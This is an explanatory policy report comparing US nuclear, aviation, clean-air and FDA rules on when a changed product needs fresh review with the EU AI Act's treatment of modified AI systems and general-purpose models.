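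These counts of updates are now out of date. The FDA's list of AI devices had grown to 1,247 by August 2025, according to Healthcare Brew (2025), more than twice as many as Wu and colleagues examined. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) found 182 recall events among 60 AI devices by November 2024. About 43% of these came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general, and devices with no reported clinical validation averaged more recalls.

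If the tests before clearance were missing something, we would expect early recalls. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA staff, describes one way this can happen. The agency often clears imaging devices for very general purposes, based on laboratory tests and overall image quality, without evidence about any particular diagnosis. In one study the paper cites, radiologists compared ordinary CT scans with scans that used less radiation and were sharpened by an AI program. They rated the AI images higher for quality but found only 136 of 161 liver tumours in them, compared with 159 in the ordinary scans. The lower radiation may account for some of the loss, since the study didn't test it separately from the AI. Even so, a reviewer who compared the two kinds of scan by image quality would have judged the new one at least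 as good as the old.

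## When does a change to something already approved call for a fresh review?

Nuclear plants, airliners and coal-fired power stations stay in use for decades, and people keep changing them. Most changes are as minor as a new valve, but some undermine the reasoning behind the original approval. American regulators have a rule in each of these industries for identifying those changes. For medical AI, which can change much faster, the FDA now lets manufacturers agree on changes with it in advance.

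### Eight questions about a nuclear plant

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses an American reactor partly on the strength of a safety analysis report. In it, the owner describes the plant, lists the accidents that might happen and calculates their effects. The rule on later changes is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, known as 50.59 after its section number. The owner may change the plant without asking the NRC if the technical specifications in the licence stay the same and the answer to each of these questions is no:

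1. Would an accident in the report become more frequent, by more than a minimal amount?
2. Would equipment important to safety become more likely to malfunction, by more than a minimal amount?
3. Would the consequences of an accident in the report get worse, by more than a minimal amount?
4. Would the consequences of such a malfunction get worse, by more than a minimal amount?
5. Could there be an accident of a different type from any in the report?
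6. Could equipment important to safety malfunction with a different result from any in the report?
7. Would the plant exceed or alter a design limit for the barriers that hold in radioactive material?
8. Would the owner depart from the methods of calculation in the report?

The owner doesn't need permission for a change that would make a known accident slightly worse, but does need it for one that would make a new type of accident possible, because nobody has analysed that accident. Unusually, the question about methods concerns how the owner knows that the plant is safe, rather than the plant itself. An AI rule with a similar question would require a fresh review when the developer switched to different safety tests, even if the model had stayed the same.

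The allowance for "minimal" increases dates from 1999, when the NRC (1999) replaced an older test that required owners to check for an "unreviewed safety question". On a strict reading of the older test, any increase in the probability of an accident counted as one. The industry and the NRC had been interpreting the rule differently, and their disagreement became public in 1996.

To put a number on the new wording, NRC staff proposed that a single change could raise the radiation dose from an accident by up to 10% of the gap between the dose the owner had calculated and the regulatory limit, unless a value in the agency's review guidance was more restrictive. Advisers to the NRC objected that nobody had properly justified the 10%, although the staff and the industry both accepted it. The advisers also wanted to know how the agency would manage a series of small changes.

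They had reason to ask. If the calculated dose is 50 and the limit is 100, the first change may add 5. That leaves a gap of 45, so the next may add 4.5. After seven changes the owner has used up about half of the original margin, and after twenty, 88%. Still, the dose never passes 100, and the series may end earlier under the review guidance. The chain of ever shorter-lived pacemaker wires had no such fixed limit.

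For most of the questions, owners compare each change with the safety report "as updated", which includes changes they have already made under the same rule, so the baseline changes over time.

Owners also answer the questions themselves. They have to keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years, and the NRC inspects a sample every three years. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), the owner of a typical reactor screened about 475 changes a year to decide whether they needed the eight questions, and only about five went on to a full evaluation. Owners across the country made about 49,000 of these decisions a year, which helps explain why the NRC doesn't make them itself.

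### The steam generators at San Onofre

The San Onofre plant in southern California had two working reactors, each with two steam generators. A steam generator is a heat exchanger in which thousands of thin tubes separate the radioactive water from the water that turns to steam. By 2004 the generators were wearing out, and the plant's owner, Southern California Edison, planned to replace all four for about $680 million.

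The new generators were the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but they were 23.6 tons heavier and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350, a different tube alloy and redesigned bars to stop the tubes vibrating. Edison decided it could install them without a licence amendment. This was normal practice. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 plants with steam generators had replaced them under 50.59, and six had first obtained an amendment.

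The NRC did some prior review when it approved changes to the technical specifications in June 2009 to support the replacement, as its *San Onofre Nuclear Generating Station, Units 2 and 3 Issuance of Amendments* (2009) records. That review did not cover the whole design.

On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of the new generators leaked after 11 months of operation. Inspectors found tubes rubbing against each other and against the bars, and eight tubes in that reactor later failed pressure tests. The other reactor's generators also showed unexpected wear. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem*, the NRC blamed vibration caused by the design changes. Edison permanently closed both reactors in June 2013, although their licences ran until 2022.

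The Inspector General, the NRC's internal watchdog, asked NRC officials whether Edison should have sought approval first and got contradictory answers. A former deputy head of the regional office believed that Edison should have applied for an amendment, and that the NRC would not have approved such a flawed design. His successor thought no amendment was necessary. A third official could not tell, because Edison might not have screened everything it needed to.

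NRC inspectors reviewed Edison's evaluation in 2009, as one of 35 items in a sample, and found nothing wrong. Specialists who reviewed it after the shutdown found conclusions without enough support and changes in method that were missing from the screening documents.

In October 2015, the NRC formally answered a petition from the environmental group Friends of the Earth. Its *Revised Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206* concluded that the rule had not required a license amendment. Edison had broken a different rule in 2008 by failing to verify that the design could withstand vibration. The decision adds that 50.59 "is not a process for verifying design adequacy".

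This is a coherent reading of the law, but it exposes a serious limit of the rule. An owner answers the eight questions from its own understanding of the design, so if it has overlooked a defect, it can honestly answer no to all of them. Someone else might have noticed the defect, but it is hard to know whether the NRC would have, because the official who thought so was speaking with hindsight and the agency's inspectors had missed simpler problems in the paperwork.

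The baseline was also unreliable. The same former official told the Inspector General that Edison had made many changes to the old generators over 25 years without recording them in the safety report. NRC staff were supposed to review each update to such reports within 90 days, but in the two branches the Inspector General checked, they had done so for only 5 of the 21 most recent updates. An AI developer that compares a new model with outdated documentation would have the same problem.

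The NRC did not change the eight questions in response to San Onofre. Its *Continuing to Learn the Lessons of San Onofre* (2015) describes a review with 17 actions, including clearer guidance and more staff training. In July 2026 the agency proposed a wider overhaul that would loosen the rule. According to the NRC, its chairman said the overhaul would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the Commission hopes to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

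The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let an owner use a computer model of the plant's risks to show that a change increases the likelihood of accidents or malfunctions minimally at most. The NRC must already have accepted the model for another purpose, and the model must fully cover the change. Owners could also switch calculation methods without permission if the NRC had approved their procedure for checking such methods.

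Calculating risks would probably give more consistent answers than asking engineers what they consider minimal. It would not have helped at San Onofre if the risk model had contained the same mistaken assumptions about vibration as the design. The provision on checking methods comes closer to addressing what went wrong there, although its effect would depend heavily on how strict the NRC was in approving the procedures.

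The NRC is also reducing the work of its independent committee of reactor experts. A rule announced in November 2026 directs the committee to focus on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Few people would have called the San Onofre generators novel, since most plants had already replaced theirs and the new generators were the same height as the old ones.

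### Which edition of the standards an aircraft must meet

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. Safety standards become stricter over time, and a manufacturer updating an old design usually wants to keep following the earlier standards. The changed product rule determines when this is allowed.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations*, a change to an aircraft and the areas it affects must normally meet the standards in force when the manufacturer applies for approval of the change. Older standards are enough if the FAA finds that the change is not significant, if the change does not affect the area in question, or if the newer standard would be impractical or would add little to safety. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles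 of construction, or if the assumptions behind its original approval no longer hold. Pressurising an unpressurised cabin is an example.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, a change requires a completely new certificate if it is so extensive that it calls for "a substantially complete investigation of compliance". The test therefore depends on how much of the old evidence still applies. This would translate fairly well to AI, where a developer could list each safety finding for the old model and mark which ones still rest on valid tests.

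The FAA adopted the rule in its present form in 2000 because small changes had been accumulating into significant differences from the original aircraft, according to its *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013). The agency must therefore judge each change together with all relevant earlier ones. But the manufacturer does not have to prove the whole aircraft safe again, only the change and the areas it affects, as the FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2012) made explicit.

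### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 in 1967. In 2017 it approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the same type certificate. The MAX had much larger engines than its predecessors, and Boeing mounted them further forward and higher on the wing. The engines' size and position tended to push the nose up in some unusual manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down by moving the horizontal tail.

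MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing increased how far the software could move the tail each time it activated, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not revise the safety assessment it had given the FAA. A faulty sensor signal set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

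Under the changed product rule, Boeing had to meet newer standards for much of what it changed, but the FAA accepted some exceptions. One covered some of the newer requirements on how an aircraft alerts its crew to faults.

The FAA then asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine the certification. The panel reported in October 2019 that the documents Boeing submitted contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It recommended that regulators assess how every change affects the whole aircraft, including the crew who fly and maintain it. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety standards and needs a new certificate.

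A new certificate might not have prevented the crashes, because engineers could have reviewed a new aircraft part by part and missed the same interaction. But the more of the old approval a manufacturer keeps, the fewer chances anyone has to examine the aircraft as a whole.

### A fixed point for comparison

Congress told the FAA in 2020 to revise the changed product rule, and the argument over how to do it continues. An advisory committee sent its latest proposals in July 2026, in the FAA's *Changed Product Rule (CPR) Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC) Addendum to Final Report* (2026).

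The most important proposal is a "reference type design", a fixed version of the aircraft against which the FAA would judge accumulated changes. If the aircraft came to differ enough from that version, the manufacturer would need a new certificate, even if the latest change was small. Foreign regulators insist that the entire reference design must have met a single edition of the standards, with no exceptions for parts that follow older ones.

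The committee does not generally favour the idea and offers it as a compromise in case the FAA goes ahead. It points out that an application for an airliner stays valid for five years, and many large changes take longer. If the standards changed in the meantime, a manufacturer could lose its reference design through delay alone and might abandon safety improvements.

The committee also wants the FAA to decide whether a change is significant by looking only at the change in the aircraft, and no longer at how far the standards have moved. That would make the test easier to apply, but a design could fall further behind modern standards without making any change to it more significant. Foreign regulators had warned that one of the committee's earlier definitions might reduce the number of changes that count as significant, and the committee simplified that definition.

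The condition about exceptions is worth copying for AI. OpenAI's July release of Sol could serve as a reference for self-improvement if OpenAI had run the relevant tests on it. The August version could not serve as one, because its self-improvement rating depended on its similarity to the July version. If developers could use only fully tested models as references, they could not carry a finding from model to model through a series of inferences from similarity.

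### When an old power plant becomes a new one

The Clean Air Act requires new power plants to have modern pollution controls but largely exempts those that already existed. An old plant loses its exemption when it undergoes a "modification", meaning any physical or operational change that increases its emissions. The owner must then get a New Source Review permit and usually install expensive controls.

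Congress expected the old plants to wear out. Many owners instead replaced worn parts and kept the plants running. The EPA had exempted routine maintenance, repair and replacement, so owners had good reason to describe large projects as routine.

The Wisconsin Electric Power Company (WEPCO) had a coal plant on Lake Michigan with units built between 1935 and 1950. It planned to replace major components, including steam drums some 60 feet long, so that the plant could run until about 2010. WEPCO argued that exchanging old parts for similar new ones did not change the plant. In *Wisconsin Electric Power Company v. Reilly* (1990), a federal appeals court disagreed, writing that this argument would open "vistas of indefinite immunity" for plant owners. The court also accepted the EPA's approach of considering a project's nature, extent, purpose, frequency and cost to decide whether it is routine,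 and agreed that this work was not.

The court sided with WEPCO on how to measure emissions. For New Source Review, the EPA had assumed the renovated plant would run at full capacity all day, every day. Almost any old plant would show an increase in emissions under that assumption. The judges told the agency to take the plant's actual operation into account.

The five factors leave a lot open to dispute. In 1999 the federal government sued seven utilities over projects, some of them many years old, that they had carried out without permits. In 2003 the EPA tried to remove the uncertainty by setting a numerical limit. An owner could replace equipment with something equivalent, without a permit, if the work cost no more than 20% of the price of replacing the whole unit and didn't change the unit's basic design or permitted emissions.

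This rule would have been simple to apply, but it could have let an owner rebuild a $500 million unit through five $100 million projects, as long as they did not count as one. In *New York v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down before it took effect. Congress had written "any physical change", and the judges held that the EPA could not exempt changes that increased emissions merely because their cost fell within the 20% limit.

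The Supreme Court considered a different ambiguity in *Environmental Defense v. Duke Energy* (2007). Between 1988 and 2000, Duke had carried out 29 projects on the boilers of its coal plants in North and South Carolina so that they would last longer and could run for more hours a day. The boilers would not emit more in any one hour. Here is how the two measures would treat such a project, with invented figures:

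| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per hour | 100 kg | 100 kg | None |
| Hours of operation per year | 5,000 | 7,000 | +40% |
| Emissions per year | 500 tonnes | 700 tonnes | +40% |

A separate part of the Act uses the hourly measure, and Duke argued that "modification" had to mean the same thing in both parts. The Supreme Court held that the EPA could define the word differently in the two programmes, and that the agency's New Source Review rules measured annual emissions. The annual figure surely matters more to people who live near the plant.

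Reviewers of AI updates face a similar choice. An update might cut the cost of each attempt at a hacking task by 90% without changing the model's success rate per attempt. A test that scores single attempts would show no change, but an attacker with a fixed budget could now make ten times as many attempts.

Annual emissions have a practical disadvantage because someone must predict them before the work begins. This is usually the owner, who knows that a high forecast will require them to get a permit. In 2017 the EPA announced that it generally would not second-guess these forecasts if owners followed the required procedure.

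### What the exemption did to investment

A rule that exempts old plants until they change gives owners a reason not to change them. In *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* (2004), John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone tested for this effect with data on factories in New York State in the 1980s. They found that New Source Review discouraged owners from modifying existing plants and did little to speed up the closure of dirty ones.

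In *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations* (2012), James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram found some evidence that owners of exempt coal-fired power plants invested less once the government began to enforce the rule more strictly, but no clear effect on fuel efficiency or emissions. The effect on investment therefore seems real, but harm to the public is harder to establish. Neither study shows what would have happened if Congress had required all plants to meet modern standards by a fixed date, which would have removed the reason to keep an old plant unchanged.

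For an AI developer, the equivalent temptation is to leave a known fault in an approved model because fixing it would trigger an expensive review. A small rule change, such as a shorter review for updates that only fix a named fault, could reduce this temptation.

Proposals from 2025 would narrow New Source Review. The New Source Review Permitting Improvement Act, introduced in the House of Representatives that January, would use a plant's maximum hourly emissions to decide whether a change counts as a modification, which is close to the test Duke had wanted. In September, the EPA announced that it would let companies start building the non-emitting parts of a site before they have a permit. That changes the timing of a review but not whether a plant needs one.

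### Agreeing on changes in advance

Filing a new 510(k) after each significant change is impractical for software that its maker could retrain every month. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device, so the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without another submission. The EU AI Act has a similar rule for changes that a provider planned at the outset.

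FDA guidance completed in December 2024 divides a plan for changing AI software into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then sets out a protocol covering the data, how it will retrain the software, the tests and their pass marks, and how it will release the update and inform users. Finally, it assesses the risks and benefits, including the combined effect of all the changes. A change that goes beyond the plan or fails its tests cannot be made under the plan.

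Whether an update needs a fresh review can depend on which tests the plan includes. When Wu and colleagues retrained chest X-ray software, it got better at the new hospital but worse on images from the original one. The update would have passed under a plan that required only a score of at least 0.85 at the new hospital, but failed if the plan had also limited the drop on the original images to 0.02.

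The 2022 law also prevents manufacturers from using a series of unreviewed updates as the starting point for the next device. If another device relies on a predicate with such a plan, the FDA compares that device with the version of the predicate the agency originally reviewed, before any changes under the plan.

Another difficulty with retraining is that the same procedure does not always produce an equally good model. In one experiment in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, researchers repeatedly trained a program to detect false answers, changing only the random starting conditions. Most versions scored about 0.97, but roughly one in five fell below the required level, and several were little better than guessing. Almost none scored close to the average. A procedure that never failed on one task could also fail in most runs on a related one, so a good record at one hospital is weak evidence that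 the procedure will work at the next.

Ruling out even fairly frequent failures would take many runs. The researchers ran each procedure 59 times. If a procedure fails 5% of the time, there is still about a 5% chance that all 59 runs will succeed. Few manufacturers will retrain a large model that often, so a plan should require a test of every version before release. It should also limit the number of attempts, because a manufacturer that retrains until one version passes may end up with one that does well only on the test.

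These plans are too recent to have the long record of the other rules. They also work only for foreseeable changes, so they suit regular retraining better than a model with unexpected new abilities.

### What separated the cases

| Rule | Who applies it first | Main measure | How it treats earlier changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants (50.59) | Owner | Effect on accidents in the safety report | They become part of the baseline |
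| Aircraft (changed product rule) | Manufacturer, subject to FAA findings | Configuration, construction and assumptions | FAA must consider them together |
| Power plants (New Source Review) | Owner | Annual emissions | Related projects count together |
| Medical AI (change control plans) | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA has authorised | Tests named in the plan | Plan must assess their combined effect |

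Self-assessment was a weakness in both the coal industry and at San Onofre, but for different reasons. The coal utilities had a financial reason to call their projects routine. At San Onofre, the main problem was that Edison did not know about the defect, and investigators did not substantiate an allegation that an employee had deliberately withheld information. Penalties can discourage self-serving answers, but honest mistakes are more likely to be found if someone outside the company examines the design. An AI rule that relies on developers' own judgement would need both penalties and outside checks.

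The choice of measure mattered most for power plants, where the same boiler project could count as a large change or no change, depending on the measure. It also mattered for the nuclear rule, whose questions concern known accidents and equipment and assume that the design works. Change control plans have an advantage because the FDA can object to a poor measure before the manufacturer has any results to defend.

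The FAA's rule had required adding up successive changes to an aircraft since 2000, but this did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. The rule was designed to catch small changes that accumulate over many years, whereas the danger on the MAX came from several changes made together, in the engines, the software and what Boeing expected of the pilots. An AI developer can create the same problem in a single release by giving a model a new tool, a longer memory and permission to act without asking, each of which may look harmless when tested alone.

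## When does EU law treat a changed AI model as a new one?

The EU AI Act contains two sets of rules on changed AI. The rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assists surgeons, compare the changed system with the version that passed an assessment, much as the American rules for reactors and aircraft do. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, depend mostly on who made the change and how much computing power they used.

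### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Under Article 3(23) of the Act, a change to a high-risk system already on the market is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose for which the system was assessed. Those requirements cover accuracy, data, human oversight and similar matters.

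The concept comes from EU product safety law. CERRE, a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, cites the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on that law, under which a manufacturer reassessing a modified product need not repeat tests on aspects the change did not affect. An AI system that counts as new because it was changed may therefore need much less than a completely new assessment.

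Under Article 43(4), a system that keeps learning after it goes on sale does not need a new assessment for changes that were planned in advance and covered in the technical documentation. Providers can therefore choose a broader first assessment, which takes more work but leaves room for more changes later.

CERRE tests the definition on a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. If the first assessment did not anticipate any of this, the changes are probably substantial. CERRE then describes four smaller changes, and the answer is much less clear for each of them:

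- The retailer uses the system for all its vacancies, still only with outside applicants.
- It retrains the system on the last twelve months of applications, and accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provided.
- The vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the system with a newer one, which makes the predictions significantly more or less accurate.

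In the third case, nobody has changed the code or the training data, but different people will get interviews. A test limited to technical changes would miss this.

A second example shows what can go wrong even when every provider follows the rules. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores how risky an operation would be for a patient. The second uses that score to suggest a dose of anaesthetic, and the third uses the same score to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward afterwards. The fourth allocates beds, partly using the third system's output.

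The first vendor then recalibrates its system on newer patient data, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The vendor had planned this update, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But suppose the alarm system watches patients less closely if their score is below 10%, and the update lowers one patient's score from 12% to 8%. The alarm system now watches that patient less closely, although its vendor has changed nothing and tested it only with the old scores. As with the 737 MAX, the danger comes from how the parts work together, and no single vendor has to examine that.

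CERRE suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns of the extra compliance work. This would help with gradual change in one system, but it would not help the hospital much unless the check covered all four systems together.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to William Fry's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), they take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 25*, a page from the official text of the Act as of 27 July 2026, incorporates the amendments.

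In June 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the Act, was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE recommends that the guidelines list changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software does. Another possible model is the Commission's draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Under that draft, a manufacturer considers whether an update creates new ways to attack the product or makes known kinds of attack more likely or more harmful. American reactor owners answer similar questions.

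### A change of user or purpose

Under Article 25, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market also takes on a provider's duties, even if it doesn't alter the software. The American tobacco ruling held that a changed label doesn't make a product new, but Article 25 determines who is responsible for the system. Customers may reasonably hold the company named on the label responsible.

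A company also becomes a provider if it uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, consider this rule clear. In their view, a personnel department that uses ChatGPT for initial screening of a few candidates immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if a person checks the results. CERRE is less sure about similar cases, such as employees who rank candidates by hand but use a chatbot to summarise the CVs. It worries that a low threshold would turn a great many ordinary users into providers.

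AI agents make this harder. An agent with access to a company's files might start comparing job candidates as one step in a larger task, even though nobody deployed it for recruitment. There may also be no earlier assessment to compare this use with, because a general-purpose system needs a conformity assessment only if it is high-risk.

### Two systems at the same time

Article 3(23) compares one system at two different times. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* points out that regulators also need to know when two systems in use at the same time count as one system, and that the Act has no test for this.

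The paper's first example is a system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak of respiratory disease among older people, the provider retrains it every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and changes how it explains its decisions. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree and want a new assessment.

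The provider has also sold licences to twelve institutions. If one hospital finds a dangerous fault, someone must decide whether the others have to act too. Their copies may have started out identical but have since changed in different ways.

The paper proposes treating two systems as the same if they have the same function, must meet the same standards for working properly, and meet them to the same degree. The last condition is measured by a single score that combines accuracy, fairness, explainability and other qualities. That makes comparison easier, but a gain in one quality could hide a loss in another. The chest X-ray software that improved at a new hospital and got worse on the original images might have kept the same overall score. A regulator would do better to compare the qualities one by one.

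### One lifecycle for the original provider

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025. That July, the European Commission published guidelines explaining how it interprets them, which its *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) introduces. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its first large training run and includes any later changes by the original provider, so even extensive fine-tuning by that provider does not create a new model. If OpenAI's July and August versions of Sol came from the same initial training run, they are one model under this rule.

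The draft that the Commission put out for consultation in April 2025 was stricter. According to Hacker and Holweg, it would have treated a provider's later version as a new model if its training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, each new model would have needed its own documentation, and its own risk assessment if it was among the most advanced, while a version that did not count as new would only have required the provider to update the existing documents.

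The difference could have mattered for models that reason at length before answering. Hacker and Holweg cite an estimate that work after the initial training may have taken 40% of the compute for OpenAI's o1. That is two-thirds as much as the initial training took, so such a model would probably have counted as new under a one-third limit.

Under the final rule, the original provider can never create a new model by modifying an old one. This avoids arguments about version numbers, but it leaves the provider's duty to keep its documentation up to date as the only way to catch important changes.

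### The one-third rule for outsiders

Different rules apply when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, they become a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission's guidelines use compute as a proxy for significant changes in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

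A company that spends 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP fine-tuning a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train uses about 13% of the original compute. If the company does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP instead. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP matches the capabilities of the most advanced models.

| | Original compute known | Original compute unknown |
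|---|---|---|
| Starting figure | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Limit (one third) | 10²⁵ FLOP | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Compute used by the outsider | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Does the outsider become a provider? | No | Yes |

Both columns describe the same modified model and differ only in what the company knows. For a model that exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the real limit is always above the fallback, so missing information can only make the rule stricter. This is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty, but it means that an outsider's legal position may depend on whether the original developer discloses a figure it would rather keep secret.

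An outsider who crosses the limit has to document only the changes made and the new training data. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay well below the limit. Its guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, and it has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026.

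### Compute and consequences

Compute is easy to count and often easy to estimate in advance, but a small amount can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech. The training might use far less than a third of the original compute, so the organisation would not become a provider. The original developer would not be responsible for a change it had not made, so nobody would have a duty under the Act to evaluate the resulting model.

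The EU could treat all fine-tuning as a substantial change unless thorough tests show that the risks have stayed much the same. Hacker and Holweg think this follows the logic of the Act most closely but would overburden small companies. They propose keeping the one-third limit and adding a "consequence scan", a structured review of what could go wrong. Exceeding the limit or failing the scan would be enough to make an outsider who changes a model a provider. Fine-tuning on carefully chosen industrial data would normally pass the scan, while changing the weights to disable a model's refusals would normally fail it, however little compute that took.

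The scan also covers changes that involve no training. A company that connects a model to a nuclear regulator's files could become the provider of a new model, even though the model itself has not changed under the definition that Sun and colleagues propose. Connecting the model to an ordinary company archive would rarely have this effect. Hacker and Holweg would reserve this treatment for catastrophic risks and leave other database mistakes to negligence law and the high-risk rules. For example, a maintenance assistant that consults an outdated manual could get a worker killed, but testing the model would not reveal that the manual was outdated.

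Their test is better than compute alone because it at least directs attention to the harm. However, one of their main arguments against relying on compute is that fine-tuning can have unexpected effects. A developer who only thinks through the consequences is likely to miss those effects, as Southern California Edison missed the vibration in its steam generators. The scan should catch obviously dangerous data, but developers would need to test the modified model to find unexpected effects. A short set of mandatory tests would cost more than a scan but much less than a complete evaluation. Pacchiardi and colleagues go further, proposing in a paper published by the Commission's Joint Research Centre to measure the change in behaviour directly.

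Hacker and Holweg also seem too willing to offset one risk against another. They would generally treat a modification as insubstantial if it reduces several risks and increases only one, provided the reduced risks matter most for the system's purpose. This could work for a hiring tool, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose, and fewer factual errors do not compensate for better advice on making a pathogen. It would be safer to apply their own statement that a substantial increase in any one relevant risk is enough to make a modification substantial.

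Whether a modification is substantial may also decide who pays for an accident. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by December 2026, treats anyone who substantially modifies a product and puts it on the market as its manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg argue that courts should use the AI Act's definition here, so that a new provider would also be a new manufacturer. Liability would cover only defects in the part the modification affected. A company whose modification is not substantial could still face a claim under national law if it was careless.

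### What forces an updated report

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Read literally, this threshold rises as the best models improve, so a model could drop out of the category because a competitor released a better one. Hacker and Holweg reject that reading because the older model would be just as dangerous as before. They prefer a fairly fixed threshold, and the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP figure supports their view.

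The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out how a company can meet these duties. The Code is voluntary, and a company may show compliance in other ways. A company that signs it must give the AI Office a Model Report before releasing a model. In the report, the company explains why the model's risks are acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

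Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

1. One of the conditions listed in the report has come about.
2. The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computing power per answer.
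3. People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
4. There has been a serious incident or a near miss involving this model or a similar one.
5. New developments cast doubt on the earlier tests, or make much better tests available.

The fourth and fifth grounds can arise even when the model has not changed. They cover new knowledge about an old model, which the *Schering* approach would not. The second ground covers a setting like OpenAI's Pro. The third resembles the American rule on significant new uses of chemicals, except that the regulator does not have to designate the use first.

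A company that deliberately changes a model must finish the updated report, and the full risk assessment behind it, before releasing the change. In other cases, it has a "reasonable amount of time" to do so. The full assessment need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate, so the company has to decide which earlier findings the change has made obsolete, considering each one individually.

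The Code also requires lighter tests at intervals throughout a model's life. The company chooses when to run them, for example after a certain time or amount of training. Depending on the results, it widens the assessment or carries out a full one.

A company must also send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk the company has identified.

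### Similarly safe models

A similarly safe model is the Code's counterpart to a device the FDA has found substantially equivalent. The company compares the model with a "safe reference model" separately for each systemic risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons.

A reference model must meet three conditions under Appendix 2 of the Code. First, it must have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the AI Office must have received the report. Second, the company must know enough about how the model works. A company is assumed to know enough about its own models, but for a competitor's model it needs everything required for a full assessment, including the weights. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

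As an exception to the first condition, a model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can serve as a reference without a full assessment. This resembles the treatment of medical devices sold before 1976, but the other two conditions still apply, and models become obsolete much faster than hip implants.

A new model is similarly safe or safer with regard to a risk if it passes these tests:

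- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference on any of the relevant light benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards, and has no other reason, that would lead it to expect a material increase in the risk.

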